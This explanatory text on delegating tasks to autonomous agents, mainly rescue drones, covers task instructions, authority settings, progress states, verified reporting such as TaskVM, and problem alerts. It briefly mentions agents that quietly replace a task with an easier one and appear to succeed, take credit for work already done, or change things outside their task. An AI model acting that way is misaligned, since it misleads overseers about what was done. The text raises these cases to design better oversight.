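An agent given a goal is responsible for the result, while an agent given a plan only has to follow it. If the camera fogs over, a drone with the goal of getting clear pictures has to clear the lens, fly the strip again or report failure. A drone with a plan can fly every strip in the right order and bring back useless pictures without departing from its instructions. A plan therefore suits an operator who knows better than the agent how to do the job and will judge the outcome herself. She can also combine methods, for example by setting a goal and adding the power line and the sheepfold.

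Under the first four methods, the agent must report when it cannot comply. Otherwise, it could quietly replace the task with an easier one. For example, a drone that found mist on the ridge might skip the ridge, finish the rest of the sector and appear to have succeeded.

A policy works differently because it ranks outcomes, and some available option always ranks highest. Miller's example is a system that shares out scarce radio capacity on a battlefield. A commander gives each type of message a value in advance. Requests for weather information might get 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if a reconnaissance task needs it from a particular satellite for a particular division. The system checks these statements from most to least specific and gives each request the value from the first one that fits. If a superior officer has a policy too, the system combines the two values, perhaps by averaging them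 or treating the superior's value as a ceiling.

The coordinator could use a policy like this if the radio link carried live video from only one drone at a time. She might assign 0.9 to a warm shape near a footpath, 0.6 to a warm shape elsewhere and 0.1 to routine pictures. Miller thinks specific instructions generally bring an operator closer to what she wants, and that policies are most useful for situations nobody can foresee.

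Standing rules also cover what tasks cannot. Dudek (2025), in *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, a German dissertation on directing drones from a fighter cockpit, points out that a task cannot express lasting wishes or specify what a drone should do when it has no task. If the coordinator has made no rule for drones that have finished their sectors, drone 1 may hover until its battery runs low.

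### A full instruction for one sector

In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, Dudek and Schulte divide a task into four components. The *action* is what to do, and the *target* is what to do it to. The target can be a point, a moving point, a line or an area. The *success criterion* is the condition that decides whether the task has succeeded. *Constraints* limit how the agent may do the task, for example by time or resources.

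The operator always has to give the action and the target. Constraints are optional. The success criterion follows from the action for some tasks, but not for a search. If success meant finding the walker, searches of at least five of the six sectors would fail however well the drones carried them out. A drone with a fogged camera would succeed if it only had to fly over all the ground. The coordinator needs a criterion that the drone can measure and will not meet if it searches badly.

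Her instruction for sector 1 might look like this:

| Component | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Action | Search for a person on the ground with the daylight and thermal cameras |
| Target | Sector 1, the area between the stream, the forest track and the ridge |
| Success criterion | Pictures of at least 95 percent of the ground, sharp enough to show a person lying down, and a map of whatever is missing |
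| Constraints | Fly 60 metres above the ground; stay 50 metres from the power line; photograph the sheepfold from two sides; finish by 15:30; land with a fifth of the battery left |
| Authority | Choose and change the track freely; ask before leaving the sector or landing anywhere but the base |

The last row is an addition to the four components.

Each constraint takes time to enter and removes some of the drone's options, so she should have a reason for each one. She includes the sheepfold because the walker's brother mentioned it, and the drone could not know that. She leaves out the direction of the strips because the drone can measure the wind better than she can.

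The second step, which Dudek and Schulte call *task assignment*, is choosing the drone that will carry out the instruction. The coordinator can name drone 1, or she can give a time and let the system pick a drone with the right camera and enough battery. Naming a drone lets her control which one she uses up, but she then has to keep track of what each has left.

Constraints can also contradict each other. A drone may be unable to photograph 95 percent of the sector by 15:30 and still land with a fifth of its battery left. Dudek and Schulte suggest that the system should check whether each task is feasible as the operator specifies it, offer alternatives if it isn't, and check it against her other tasks when she assigns it. They also suggest that the agent describe its intended actions before it starts. She could tell within seconds from a description such as "eleven strips from north to south,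 sheepfold last" whether the drone had interpreted the task correctly, while the task was still easy to change.

### Calling a play

Writing out such an instruction six times would be tedious. With Playbook, the operator can instead call a prepared template, or *play*, by name and adjust it. Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. It works in four steps:

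1. The operator calls a play. The prototype offers three, among them "Airfield Denial", an attack that stops an enemy from using an airfield.
2. She supplies the items that this play requires, which are a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She marks them on a map. She can choose the aircraft too, or leave that to the planner.
3. She presses "Finish Plan" to hand the rest to the planner, or she expands a subtask. If she opens the flight to the target, for instance, she can choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, set limits on height, or fix individual waypoints. The menus contain only options that are feasible at that moment.
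4. The planner completes the plan, or it reports that no workable plan fits her instructions. This would happen if she had picked a target beyond the range of the aircraft's fuel.

In the prototype, an operator could make a viable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, one for the play and four for its required points. Miller describes this as an extreme case, and an operator who wants more control over the details has to make more selections.

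Playbook can fill in the rest because the interface and the planner share a *task model*, which breaks tasks into subtasks. The model records which subtasks a play requires, which are optional, and their order. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a ground attack always includes flying in, attacking and flying out. Suppressing the enemy's air defences is optional, but a plan that includes it must use one of three known methods.

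The designers also have to decide how finely to break the tasks down. Miller and colleagues set two stopping points, the lowest task that a person would want to command and the lowest task that the automation has to reason about to control the vehicle. The coordinator may never want to command anything smaller than "go to this point", but the drone's software has to work out speeds and headings.

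A "Search sector" play for the rescue might require only a boundary and a finishing time, and use standard values for height, camera and success criterion. The coordinator could then start all six searches with a few entries each. But a standard height that works over short grass may be too great over bracken, so the play should display the values it is using and let her change them for a difficult sector.

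The five selections describe how the interface works but contain little about how well people plan with it. When Miller described the prototype, he had built only the methods for giving plans and things to include. He had built policies in a separate system and had not yet rigorously tested either system with users. He also concedes that a poorly trained or badly matched subordinate can create more work than it saves. Later experiments measured how people perform with plays and provide evidence on whether delegation lowers workload.

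It is less clear whether plays are better than single tasks or open goals. *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023), a student thesis at Radboud University, compared all three in a simulated kitchen where people cooked with an AI teammate whose abilities were impaired to different degrees. Each form had strengths and weaknesses in performance, trust, people's sense of control and their view of who was responsible. One student project with a cooking simulation cannot settle the question for rescue work, but its results do not support always delegating at the highest level the agent can handle.

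### How much authority to attach

For most decisions, the coordinator can set the drone to ask first, to act unless she vetoes the action in time, or to act and then report. The first two settings are called management by consent and management by exception. The three settings are levels 5, 6 and 7 in the usual short version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The settings differ most when she does not answer, because only a drone that needs permission will wait. She can choose between them by comparing the harm of a needless wait with the harm of a wrong action. Waiting for permission to re-fly a blurred strip wastes battery, and doing it without permission does little harm, so the drone should act and report. Landing beside a possible casualty could injure someone, so the drone should ask first.

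A veto window can be too short to use, as it was for the Patriot crews. In the fan-out example, each drone waited an average of 45 seconds before the coordinator turned to it. With a 30-second window, many actions would begin before she had looked at them. She would effectively have given the drones permission to act and report, while believing she could still stop them.

*Designing by Degree* (Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) applies different settings within one mission. It describes interfaces designed at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, for directing a fleet of uncrewed boats. In one version, the system proposed tasks and the operator selected among them. In the other, the operator set goals, and the system generated tasks and carried them out unless the operator intervened afterwards. Two naval experts tried both versions, and their preference varied with the situation. The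 designers then combined the two, so that the boats carry out routine manoeuvres and report afterwards but need approval for safety-critical actions. Some tasks can be locked before the mission so that they always require approval, and nobody can switch them to automatic while it is under way.

The names of such settings can mislead. In the design by van Tuijn and colleagues, "human-approved execution" begins when the operator approves an action, but also when a visible countdown ends without an answer. In the terms used here, the second case is acting unless vetoed. If an operator relied on the name and left her desk, the boat could carry out an action she never approved.

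Their scale also ties authority to the kind of instruction, so an operator who delegates a goal can intervene only after the system has begun to act. Miller treats the two separately, so the coordinator could give drone 1 a goal and still insist on approving its track before it takes off. This seems better when an agent is new or its reliability is in doubt, because she benefits from its planning without having to trust the plan. The mixed design is still a concept. Two further experts tried it, and the evaluation gathered their opinions but did not measure whether operators made fewer mistakes.

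### Who may change the authority

The right setting may change during the search. Drone 2 might need close control near the power line and very little on the open slope beyond. In *adaptable automation*, the operator changes the setting, while in *adaptive automation* the system changes it, for example because it detects that she is overloaded. Van Tuijn and colleagues use "adaptive" more broadly, for any arrangement in which the division of work can change during the mission, including when a person makes the change.

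Adaptable automation keeps the coordinator in charge and lets her know who is deciding what. But changing a setting takes attention, and she has little to spare when she most needs to delegate. If four drones are waiting for approval, she may be too busy answering them to notice that she could let them proceed without it.

An adaptive system could notice the queue and immediately give the drones more authority. But it could also do this when the queue had formed for a good reason, such as her being on the radio to a ground team that had found a rucksack in sector 5. She might then return to the map believing that drone 3 was still waiting for her, when it had already flown on.

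She could avoid some of this by setting the rule in advance. For example, she might let the system release drones to re-fly blurred strips whenever more than two requests are waiting, as long as it shows a clear notice on the map, and require her approval for landings. The system would still choose when to make the changes she had allowed.

### Voice, touch or gaze

After deciding what to delegate, an operator still has to enter the instruction, often while doing something else. Dudek compared ways of entering instructions in a study of eight German Air Force pilots with 102 to 2,100 flying hours in fighters. After three hours of training, each pilot completed 12 simulated missions, directing three drones to attack vehicles before they crossed a river.

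The pilots gave tasks by voice, by touchscreen gestures, or by looking at an object and pressing a button on the flight controls. They could choose freely among these methods in a quarter of the missions. In two thirds of all missions they also had a second job, either answering certain radio calls or pressing a button when a red triangle appeared on the map.

| | Touch | Voice | Gaze and buttons | Free choice |
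|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked | 85.5% | 84.8% | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| Wrong vehicles attacked, leaving out each pilot's first mission | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Median time to give a task | 8.9 s | 9.1 s | 10.4 s | n/a |
| Median workload rating | 50.8 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 49.6 |

Dudek judged voice the best method overall, although touch did slightly better on targets and workload. The pilots also preferred voice, and used it for 76 percent of tasks when they had the choice. They said they based their choice mainly on reliability and speed, and gave little weight to effort.

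Gaze was the slowest method on average but the fastest when conditions were good. In the quickest tenth of each pilot's attempts, the median was 3.8 seconds for gaze, 4.3 for touch and 5.8 for voice. Gaze worked poorly when symbols crowded together on the map and pilots could not pick out the one they wanted, and several then switched to voice. Pilots also did worse at their second job when it used the same channel as the delegation. For example, those who gave tasks by voice missed more radio calls.

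Having a choice did not clearly improve performance. Dudek still recommends offering two very different methods, so the operator has an alternative when one works badly. With eight pilots and such small differences, how people switched is more informative than the ranking. A coordinator who spends much of the search talking to ground teams by radio would probably do better to assign sectors by touch, especially since six large sectors are easy to tell apart on a map.

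### An agent that criticises the instruction

The agent can also help get the instruction right. It can propose settings for the operator to accept or change, or it can let her choose them and criticize her choices only if it finds a problem. Dudek expected proposals to be quicker, but he expected criticism to make people better at catching the system's errors, since they would already have worked out their own answer.

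The same eight pilots tested both systems. A new group of objects appeared on the map every 20 seconds, and the pilot had to choose the direction of attack and the type of fuse so that a strike would destroy the enemy objects and spare the neutral ones. The map displayed the expected damage. Each pilot completed one mission of 24 groups with each system, and by design, the system gave wrong advice on four groups per mission. Some groups had no correct setting, which left 160 attackable groups for each system across all pilots.

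| | Proposals | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable targets attacked | 93.8% | 89.4% |
| Median time to choose the settings | 6.3 s | 10.6 s |
| Wrong settings, out of 160 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong settings when the system worked, out of 136 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong settings when it gave bad advice, out of 24 | 1 | 3 |

Proposals were faster, as expected, and the pilots also found them less demanding. Dudek rejected the hypothesis that criticism would help the pilots deal with system errors. The pilots rated the critic's errors as more obvious than the proposal system's, so criticism might still make errors easier to notice, but they also found the critic's errors more confusing. In all three cases where bad criticism led to a wrong setting, the pilot had accepted the system's answer without checking it.

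Some pilots submitted wrong settings on purpose to make the critic supply the solution. This accounted for eight of the 15 occasions on which the critic objected to a wrong setting. Using the critic this way turns criticism into a slower kind of proposal and removes the independent judgement that was supposed to be its advantage. One remedy Dudek suggests is a critic that does not let the user adopt its solution directly.

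He recommends proposals for frequent, minor decisions and criticism for rare, important ones. The experiment did not test this division, and there were too few errors to show which system is safer. The difference in time supports part of his recommendation. If criticism took the coordinator the same extra 4.3 seconds per decision, it would add about 26 seconds to six sector assignments, but nearly nine minutes to 120 waypoints. When assigning sectors, she would have time for a critic that warned her that strips flown at 60 metres would leave gaps between the pictures, and left her to choose a new height.

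## Reporting progress and results

While a drone is in the air, it can send the coordinator a *progress state*, which describes how far the task has progressed rather than the drone's individual actions. This is more useful than sending every log entry or sending nothing until the drone lands.

### Turning a log into a progress state

Suppose a drone is searching sector 4 with the same success criterion as in sector 1, sharp pictures of at least 95 percent of the ground. It has to finish by 14:45 and land with a fifth of its battery left. The drone has divided the sector into 20 equal strips, and each takes 2 minutes to fly. By 14:10 its log has hundreds of entries, including these:

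| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 13:36 | Take-off, battery 100% |
| 13:38 | Strip 1 started |
| 13:47 | Heading corrected 4 degrees for crosswind |
| 13:54 | Strip 8 finished, 20 pictures, sharpness check failed |
| 13:56 | Strip 9 finished, 20 pictures, sharpness check failed |
| 14:10 | Strip 16 finished, 20 pictures, sharpness check passed, battery 49% |

The software first groups the entries by subtask. The subtasks come from the task model, and here they are flying out, covering the ground and flying home. The heading correction and the pictures all belong to covering the ground, so none of them needs its own line in a report. The battery readings matter for the whole task because the drone has to land with charge in reserve.

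It then compares each group with the success criterion. The drone has flown 16 of 20 strips, or 80 percent. But the pictures from strips 8 and 9 are blurred, so only 14 strips, or 70 percent of the ground, count as covered.

To reach 95 percent, the drone needs 19 sharp strips, five more than it has. It can get those five by flying the four remaining strips and repeating one of the blurred ones. That takes 10 minutes, so the forecast finish time is 14:20, well before the deadline.

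Finally, the software works out the battery margin. The drone has used 51 percent of its battery in 34 minutes, or 1.5 percentage points a minute. Ten more minutes of searching and 2 minutes of flying home will use another 18 points. The drone should land with 31 percent, which is 11 points more than it needs.

The coordinator receives one line: "Sector 4, 70% imaged at the required resolution, finish expected 14:20, battery reserve sufficient."

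She doesn't need the exact battery level because there are 11 points to spare. If the margin were 1 point, a headwind on the way home could use it up, and the report should give her the figure instead of the word "sufficient". The forecast also assumes that the repeated strip will be sharp. If strips 8 and 9 both blur again, the drone will end up with 90 percent and miss its criterion.

### Why counting steps misleads

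A step count can be high when nothing has been achieved, though counting steps is much easier than measuring progress against the success criterion. Suppose a drone's plan for photographing a small sector has ten steps: take off, fly out, fly seven strips and fly home. The lens fogs at take-off and stays fogged. After the last strip the drone has finished nine of the ten steps, so a step counter shows 90 percent. But it has no usable pictures and flying home won't produce any, so it has achieved nothing against the success criterion.

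A step count can mislead even when nothing has gone wrong. A drone taking a blanket and a radio to the walker may have finished nine steps out of ten, but the walker has neither until the drone releases the pack. A percentage is of little use for a task like this, and a report such as "Carrying the pack, ready to release at 14:35" would be better.

SKAO's *Lifecycle and Progress Reporting* describes a working system that calculates progress in much this way. SKAO is the observatory building the Square Kilometre Array radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, and its Task Tracker follows long-running commands. A finished task counts as 100, and a task that gives no progress information counts as 0. Overall progress is the average of the command's tasks. If two of four tasks are complete, the third reports 50 and the fourth reports nothing, progress is 250 ÷ 4, or 62.5 percent. By default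 the tracker works in steps of 10 percent, so the operator would see 60. The task counted as 0 might be almost finished or might not have begun.

SKAO calls its average progress figure approximate, warns against using it to infer timing or the order of tasks, and tells users to rely only on the final completion notice for the outcome. An average of this kind shows that a command is still progressing, but an operator could not safely use it to decide whether to wait or change her plan.

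### What each state commits the agent to

Many systems also label a task with its current stage, and an operator has to know what each label means. *Lifecycle* sets out the labels that Anduril, a US defence company, uses in its software for assigning tasks to machines. The table compares them with SKAO's.

| Stage | SKAO | Anduril | What the operator can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | No separate state | Machine receipt, then acknowledged | The agent has the task but has not agreed to do it |
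| Accepted | Queued | Will comply | The agent intends to do the task but has not started |
| Under way | In progress | Executing | The agent is working on the task now |
| Successful | Completed | Done, OK | The work is over and counts as a success |
| Unsuccessful | Failed, rejected or aborted | Done, not OK | The work is over, and the task may still need doing |

Coordinators can easily mistake "acknowledged" for "will comply". If the coordinator takes an acknowledgement from drone 2 as a promise, she may cross sector 5 off her list before any drone has agreed to search it.

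The final labels also need care. Anduril uses "done, not OK" both for a task that failed and for one that the operator cancelled, so it asks the agent to include a descriptive error message with this label. SKAO has separate labels for failed, rejected and aborted commands. Anduril's "done, OK" can also follow an operator's request to complete the task. If the coordinator told a drone to finish early, the label alone might not show that the drone had covered only 60 percent of the sector.

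Neither system lets a task's status change after it reaches a final state. SKAO's tracker sends exactly one completion notice and ignores late or duplicate updates from finished tasks, while Anduril numbers each status change. Without these rules, when a radio link fades behind a ridge, an old "executing" message could arrive after "done" and reopen the sector on the coordinator's map. Because a finished task can't be reopened, she has to issue a new one if she later finds a gap in the pictures.

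SKAO also separates the result of a command from the device's state. A command can fail and leave the device in a normal state, such as idle. Similarly, a drone that is back at base and ready to fly may have finished searching its sector or abandoned the search. The coordinator's map therefore needs separate marks for the drone and the sector.

### Feedback before, during and after the task

A task can stay in the "executing" state for 45 minutes, and the operator can't tell from that label what is happening. Dudek and Schulte listed the feedback that might help at each stage of a delegated drone task and sorted it into three modes. *Transparency* discloses what the agent has decided, *assistance* helps with a fault or a mistaken instruction, and *interaction* lets the operator intervene in details below the level of the task.

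| When | Feedback | Mode | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Problems with the instruction, and alternatives | Assistance | "Cannot finish before 14:15. Allow more time?" |
| Before | The intended actions | Transparency | "Twenty strips, west to east" |
| During | The current action, perhaps with reasons and expected changes | Transparency | "Repeating strip 8 because gusts blurred it" |
| During | A choice for the operator | Interaction | "Gully or ridge next?" |
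| During | A change in whether the task is likely to succeed | Transparency | "Now expecting only 90 percent" |
| After | Success or failure, and the resources used | Transparency | "Criterion met, 69 percent of battery used" |

Dudek and Schulte's reason for offering the operator a choice, even though it seems to defeat the purpose of delegating, is that someone who contributes to a long task may stay more alert than someone who only watches it. *Experimental Evaluation of a Scalable Autonomy Concept for Cognitive Agents* (Rudnick and Schulte, 2017) reports an experiment comparing three levels of pilot access to reconnaissance drones' lower-level functions: no access, unrestricted access, and access only after the pilot had entered a mission task to make the intention clear. Missions went significantly better with access than without it, and workload stayed at a normal level. This supports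 giving operators access to lower-level functions, but it does not show that the drone should keep asking them questions.

The scheme lists what drones could report, and an operator who received all of it from three drones would have little time for anything else. In his fighter cockpit, Dudek presented each kind of information differently. A small icon beside the aircraft on the map shows its current action, since actions change too often to announce. A synthetic voice announces milestones, such as reaching a target or finishing a task, because the pilot can hear them while looking elsewhere. Decisions that depart from the drone's usual behaviour appear in a pop-up beside the aircraft, where the pilot can also see what the drone does next.

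With three spoken milestones per sector (started, arrived and finished), the coordinator would hear 18 messages over the whole search. If the drones announced every strip, and all six sectors had 20 strips, she would hear 120, as many interruptions as she would have had from approving waypoints. Even 18 may be too many if she spends most of the search on the radio, so she might then prefer milestones on the map.

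### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

The *situation awareness-based agent transparency* (SAT) model sorts information about an agent into three levels, based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and its current condition, Level 2 covers why it is doing it, and Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is.

At 14:18 the drone in sector 4 has flown its last new strip and turned back. Its report could contain:

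- **Level 1:** Repeating strip 8.
- **Level 2:** Gusts blurred the first pictures, and one more sharp strip will meet the criterion.
- **Level 3:** Finish expected at 14:20, or at 14:22 if strip 8 blurs again and strip 9 has to replace it.

The one-line report from 14:10 had information from levels 1 and 3 but gave no reasons. That is sensible while the task is going well, but the coordinator needs the reasons once she has to make a decision. The coverage figure would be the same whether gusts blurred the pictures or the lens fogged. She can let the drone try again if gusts were the cause, but if the lens has fogged, another pass would waste battery and she should bring the drone home.

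*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* proposes extending the model so that information flows both ways, on the grounds that an agent working as a teammate also needs to understand the people it works with. For example, a drone that knew a ground team had entered sector 4 would not report each team member as a possible sighting.

### Does more feedback help?

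Denk, Clauss and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental Evaluation of Varying Feedback of a Cognitive Agent System*, tested whether extra information could add to an operator's workload, since it takes time to read. They compared basic feedback with full high-level feedback for operators who gave high-level commands to an agent on board a drone. Full feedback significantly reduced interaction times and task-related activity when operators had to replan in flight, but had no significant effect while they were preparing the mission before take-off.

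A likely explanation is that before take-off the operator has just made the plan herself and the agent has done nothing that needs explaining. When she replans in flight, she first has to work out what the drone has done and what it was about to do. The abstract omits the effect sizes and the number of participants. It also doesn't specify what full feedback added, so the result supports richer reports for replanning but doesn't show which part of them helped.

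More experiments have studied transparency in general. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) found 17 that compared different levels of transparency in safety-critical work. Over half had a military setting, and others involved self-driving cars, airliners and nuclear plants.

Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness. Transparency improved it in some and had no effect in others, but made it worse in none. Workload increased in only two experiments and otherwise stayed the same or fell. In one of the two, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, which the experimenters attributed to the extra text people had to read. Performance results were more mixed. People often judged an agent's proposals more accurately when they could see its reasoning, but in one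 experiment they also took longer to respond.

Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency looks promising when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it, and that transparency does not seem to increase workload. They do not extend this conclusion to people who only watch an agent.

Three of the experiments in the review, by Skraaning and Jamieson, show that the effects of feedback depend on what it contains and where it appears. All three used licensed operators in simulated nuclear control rooms. In the first two, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, often right beside them, and workload fell. Situation awareness did not improve when the feedback covered only which equipment had failed, but it did when spoken feedback added the reason, which is level 2 information.

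In the third experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate screens listed its current and past activities. The screens didn't improve situation awareness or workload, and operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant. Perhaps they were watching the agent's screens instead of the plant. If so, it would be better to show the coordinator the drones' progress on the map she already uses than on a separate screen.

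The evidence has several weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 experiments did not use experts, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The experiments also added information in layers, so people who saw an agent's predictions usually saw its status and reasons as well. This makes it hard to tell how useful the predictions would be alone. Results also depended on how situation awareness was measured, as one experiment found a benefit when it tested what people knew but not when they rated their own awareness.

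Van de Merwe's later dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes an experiment in which 34 navigators supervised ships that avoided collisions automatically. Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. This fits the review's conclusion, with participants who know the job. It also suggests that good reports usually help by keeping operators better informed, and that operators who want less work will have to reduce it by delegating or by checking the agent less often.

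Looking at the drone less often could save time. In the calculation for sector 4, the coordinator looked at it four times for a minute each. If she instead read a progress state for 10 seconds each time, she would save 3 minutes 20 seconds per sector, or 20 minutes over six sectors. But she would be relying on the report being true.

### Claimed progress and checked progress

Progress is *claimed* if only the agent has reported it, and *checked* if something else has compared that report with the actual state of the work. For example, a drone that has followed its flight plan might report that it covered a sector. A computer on the ground could check this by measuring how much of the sector the drone's pictures show in focus.

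*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents the TaskVM system, which does this for agents that operate ordinary software by reading the screen and clicking. The paper's example is postponing a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking has to stay the same. If the agent reports only that it has finished, the user does not know whether both changes took effect or whether the agent also moved the flight.

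TaskVM therefore records a task as three sets of facts. The *desired state* is what the agent should bring about, the *preservation scope* is what it must leave alone, and the *observed state* is what the applications currently display. A task counts as finished only if:

(observed state satisfies desired state) and (observed state satisfies preservation scope)

An agent that moved the briefing correctly but also changed the flight would fail. The system works in this order:

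1. The user sets or edits the desired state and marks the facts to preserve.
2. The agent carries out the changes through the normal screen, with clicks and keystrokes.
3. A separate verifier takes fresh screenshots and compares them with both sets of facts. It also looks for evidence that the agent made the change, so that the agent cannot take credit for something that was already true.
4. The task closes only if the verifier confirms it.

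The verifier does not receive the agent's instructions or reasoning. But in the experiments it ran on the same OpenAI model as the agent, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two could make the same mistakes.

TaskVM was tested on 36 tasks against two agents that used the same model without this structure. One agent acted directly on what it saw, and the other wrote a plan first. An outside test program with access to the applications' true state checked the results.

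| | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that met every condition | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Average share of conditions met | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| Average time per task | 9.2 min | 4.2 min | 3.1 min |

The direct agent often stopped before a web page had saved its changes, and the planning agent altered neighbouring fields when it revised its plan. A user who relied on the agents' own reports would have missed such errors. However, TaskVM passed only three more tasks than the direct agent and still failed 15. The pass rate also measures how often tasks turned out right, not how often the verifier judged them correctly. An operator who reads "verified" needs to know the verifier's accuracy more than the pass rate.

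TaskVM took 5 minutes longer per task than the direct agent, partly because of the checks. The operator loses no time unless she is waiting for the result. The delay would be worthwhile if it saved her even 2 minutes of her own checking.

Yang and colleagues also had 37 people supervise agents with TaskVM and with a chat window beside a live view of the screen. Both interfaces showed recordings of the same agent runs, so any difference had to come from the interface or how people used it. With TaskVM, people rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for chat, and felt significantly more able to stop and correct the agent.

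Trust clearly rose with TaskVM, but the evidence that people understood more is weak, which is a reason for caution about overtrust. People answered 85 percent of questions about the state of the task correctly with TaskVM and 73 percent with chat, but only eight people answered such questions in both conditions, and the difference among them was not significant. People corrected the agent successfully equally often with both interfaces. Workload was 30 out of 100 with TaskVM and 39 with chat, but this difference could also be due to chance.

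Fourteen of the participants came back to try their own tasks with a live agent. Some asked for videos that did not exist in the simulated applications, and TaskVM reported that it could not find them instead of substituting something similar. Three people found these failed searches frustrating, but a report that the agent found nothing is more useful than one that presents the wrong video as a success.

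Even a checked report covers only what the checker can see. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a booking page shows a new date, but this does not prove that the airline has processed the refund. Similarly, a computer can check whether the drone's pictures are sharp and cover the ground, but not whether someone is lying under the bracken.

### What a result report has to contain

When the drone finishes sector 4, the coordinator has to decide whether to accept the search. A bare "completed" would leave her to trust the drone blindly or go through the whole search again. A better report would include the following:

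| Part | Sector 4 at 14:20 | What it saves her |
|---|---|---|
| Result against the criterion | Met, with sharp pictures of 95% of the ground | Working out the coverage |
| What is missing | Strip 9, along the eastern gully | Looking for gaps |
| Evidence | 380 sharp pictures with times and positions, checked by the ground computer | Flying the sector again to be sure |
| Departures from the instruction | Strip 12 flown at 70 metres to clear trees | Reading the log |
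| Findings and their limits | No person detected, but bracken hides the ground in strips 3 to 5 | Mistaking "not seen" for "not there" |
| Resources and lasting effects | Battery at 34%, drone still over the sector, nothing dropped | Asking what the drone can do next |

The second row may change her decision even though the search met its criterion. A gully is a likely place for an injured walker to shelter, so she may want strip 9 searched after all. Searching it would take 2 minutes while the drone is still overhead, or 6 minutes, including the flight out and back, if the drone had already landed. The 2-minute search would use 3 percentage points of battery, which the drone can spare. The drone should therefore send its result before it leaves the sector.

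She can also test the evidence by checking a random sample. If the ground computer's check was faulty and 10 percent of the pictures are blurred, opening 30 at random gives her about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of seeing at least one blurred picture. At 5 seconds per picture, this takes two and a half minutes. This sample is enough to catch a fogged lens, and if the pictures are sharp, she can reasonably accept that the drone covered the ground.

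The same sample would do little to confirm that nobody is there. If the walker appears in only two of the 380 pictures and the software missed both, 30 random pictures have about a 15 percent chance of including at least one of them. For that part of the result, she still needs a volunteer to recheck the most likely places.

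## Reporting problems and stepping in

If the drone's lens fogs on the third strip, the result report comes too late to help the coordinator. She needs a *problem report*, a message that a task has failed, is likely to fail, or needs her decision. Each report interrupts her, so the drone should send one only if she can use it. She should be able to act on it without reading a log.

### Four kinds of problem

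| Problem | Example | What the drone needs from her |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot do the task as specified | No route covers 95 percent of sector 2 by 15:30 and leaves a fifth of the battery | A looser constraint or a different task |
| The task will probably miss its success criterion | Mist on the ridge has cut the coverage forecast to 80 percent | A decision to continue, wait or stop |
| A choice exceeds the agent's authority | A line of footprints leads out of the sector | Permission or a refusal |
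| The agent cannot tell what state it is in | Under a cliff, two position readings differ by 200 metres | An outside observation, or an order to climb and hold |

The right response to one kind can be useless for another. If the constraints contradict each other, repeating strips only wastes battery. Constraints can come into conflict during the flight even if the system found the task feasible before take-off, for example if a headwind slows the drone. A forecast of 80 percent could be wrong, so the report should include how likely the shortfall is. If the drone only needs permission, nothing has gone wrong, and it can often search another part of the sector while it waits.

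A drone that cannot determine its own state also has to correct its earlier reports. If it has been unable to fix its position for ten minutes, it cannot tell what ground its latest pictures show, and it should withdraw the coverage figure for that time. Filling in missing data with a plausible guess can be worse than reporting that the data is missing. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, as Cummings and colleagues describe it, a relief valve stuck open and nothing in the control room indicated this. No instrument showed the coolant level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred from another reading that the level was acceptable, and then took actions that made the accident worse.

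### What to put in the report

The coordinator needs to know which task the problem affects, what will happen if she does nothing, how long she has to decide, and what her options are. For a fogged lens, the report might be: "In Sector 5, my lens is probably fogged, and coverage will stop at 60 percent. I can hover in the sun to clear it or return to base. If you don't answer by 14:28, I will return to base."

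The deadline is the last moment when an option still works, which can be well before the failure. Here the drone has to return at 14:40 because of its battery, but clearing the lens takes 4 minutes and the remaining strips take 8, so she has to choose by 14:28.

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which forecasts at 7:00 show a possible incident in one area at about 9:00 and another elsewhere at about 8:30. The operator has three ways to correct the 9:00 incident if it happens. For the 8:30 incident she has only one preventive measure, and she has to decide on it within a couple of minutes. She should therefore deal with the 8:30 incident at once, even though the forecast may be wrong. The 9:00 incident can wait, and a new simulation at 8:00 might show that it is no longer expected.

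The last sentence of the drone's message covers the case where she does not answer. What the drone may do then depends on the authority she gave it.

### When a report is worth an interruption

The drone should report immediately if:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the problem is real, L is the loss she avoids by hearing about it now, and C is the loss the interruption causes. Suppose the lens seems to fog 5 minutes into a 45-minute flight. If it has, the other 40 minutes will produce no usable pictures, so L is 40 minutes. If an interruption takes 3 minutes, the drone should report when p is above 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5 percent, so a suspicion that is wrong 12 times out of 13 would still be worth reporting.

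L covers only the loss from waiting. If the coordinator is due to look at the drone in 10 minutes anyway, an immediate report saves at most 10 minutes, and the threshold rises to 30 percent. If the lens fogs at the start of the last 2-minute strip, interrupting her takes more time than it could save, even at 100 percent confidence. The drone can note the blurred strip in its result report instead.

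The calculation also treats a minute of flying and a minute of the coordinator's time as equally valuable. If her time is what limits the search, she might count each of her minutes as two minutes of flying, which would double the threshold to 15 percent. If the drone might be heading for a power line, she could lose it, so even a very small chance is enough to justify stepping in.

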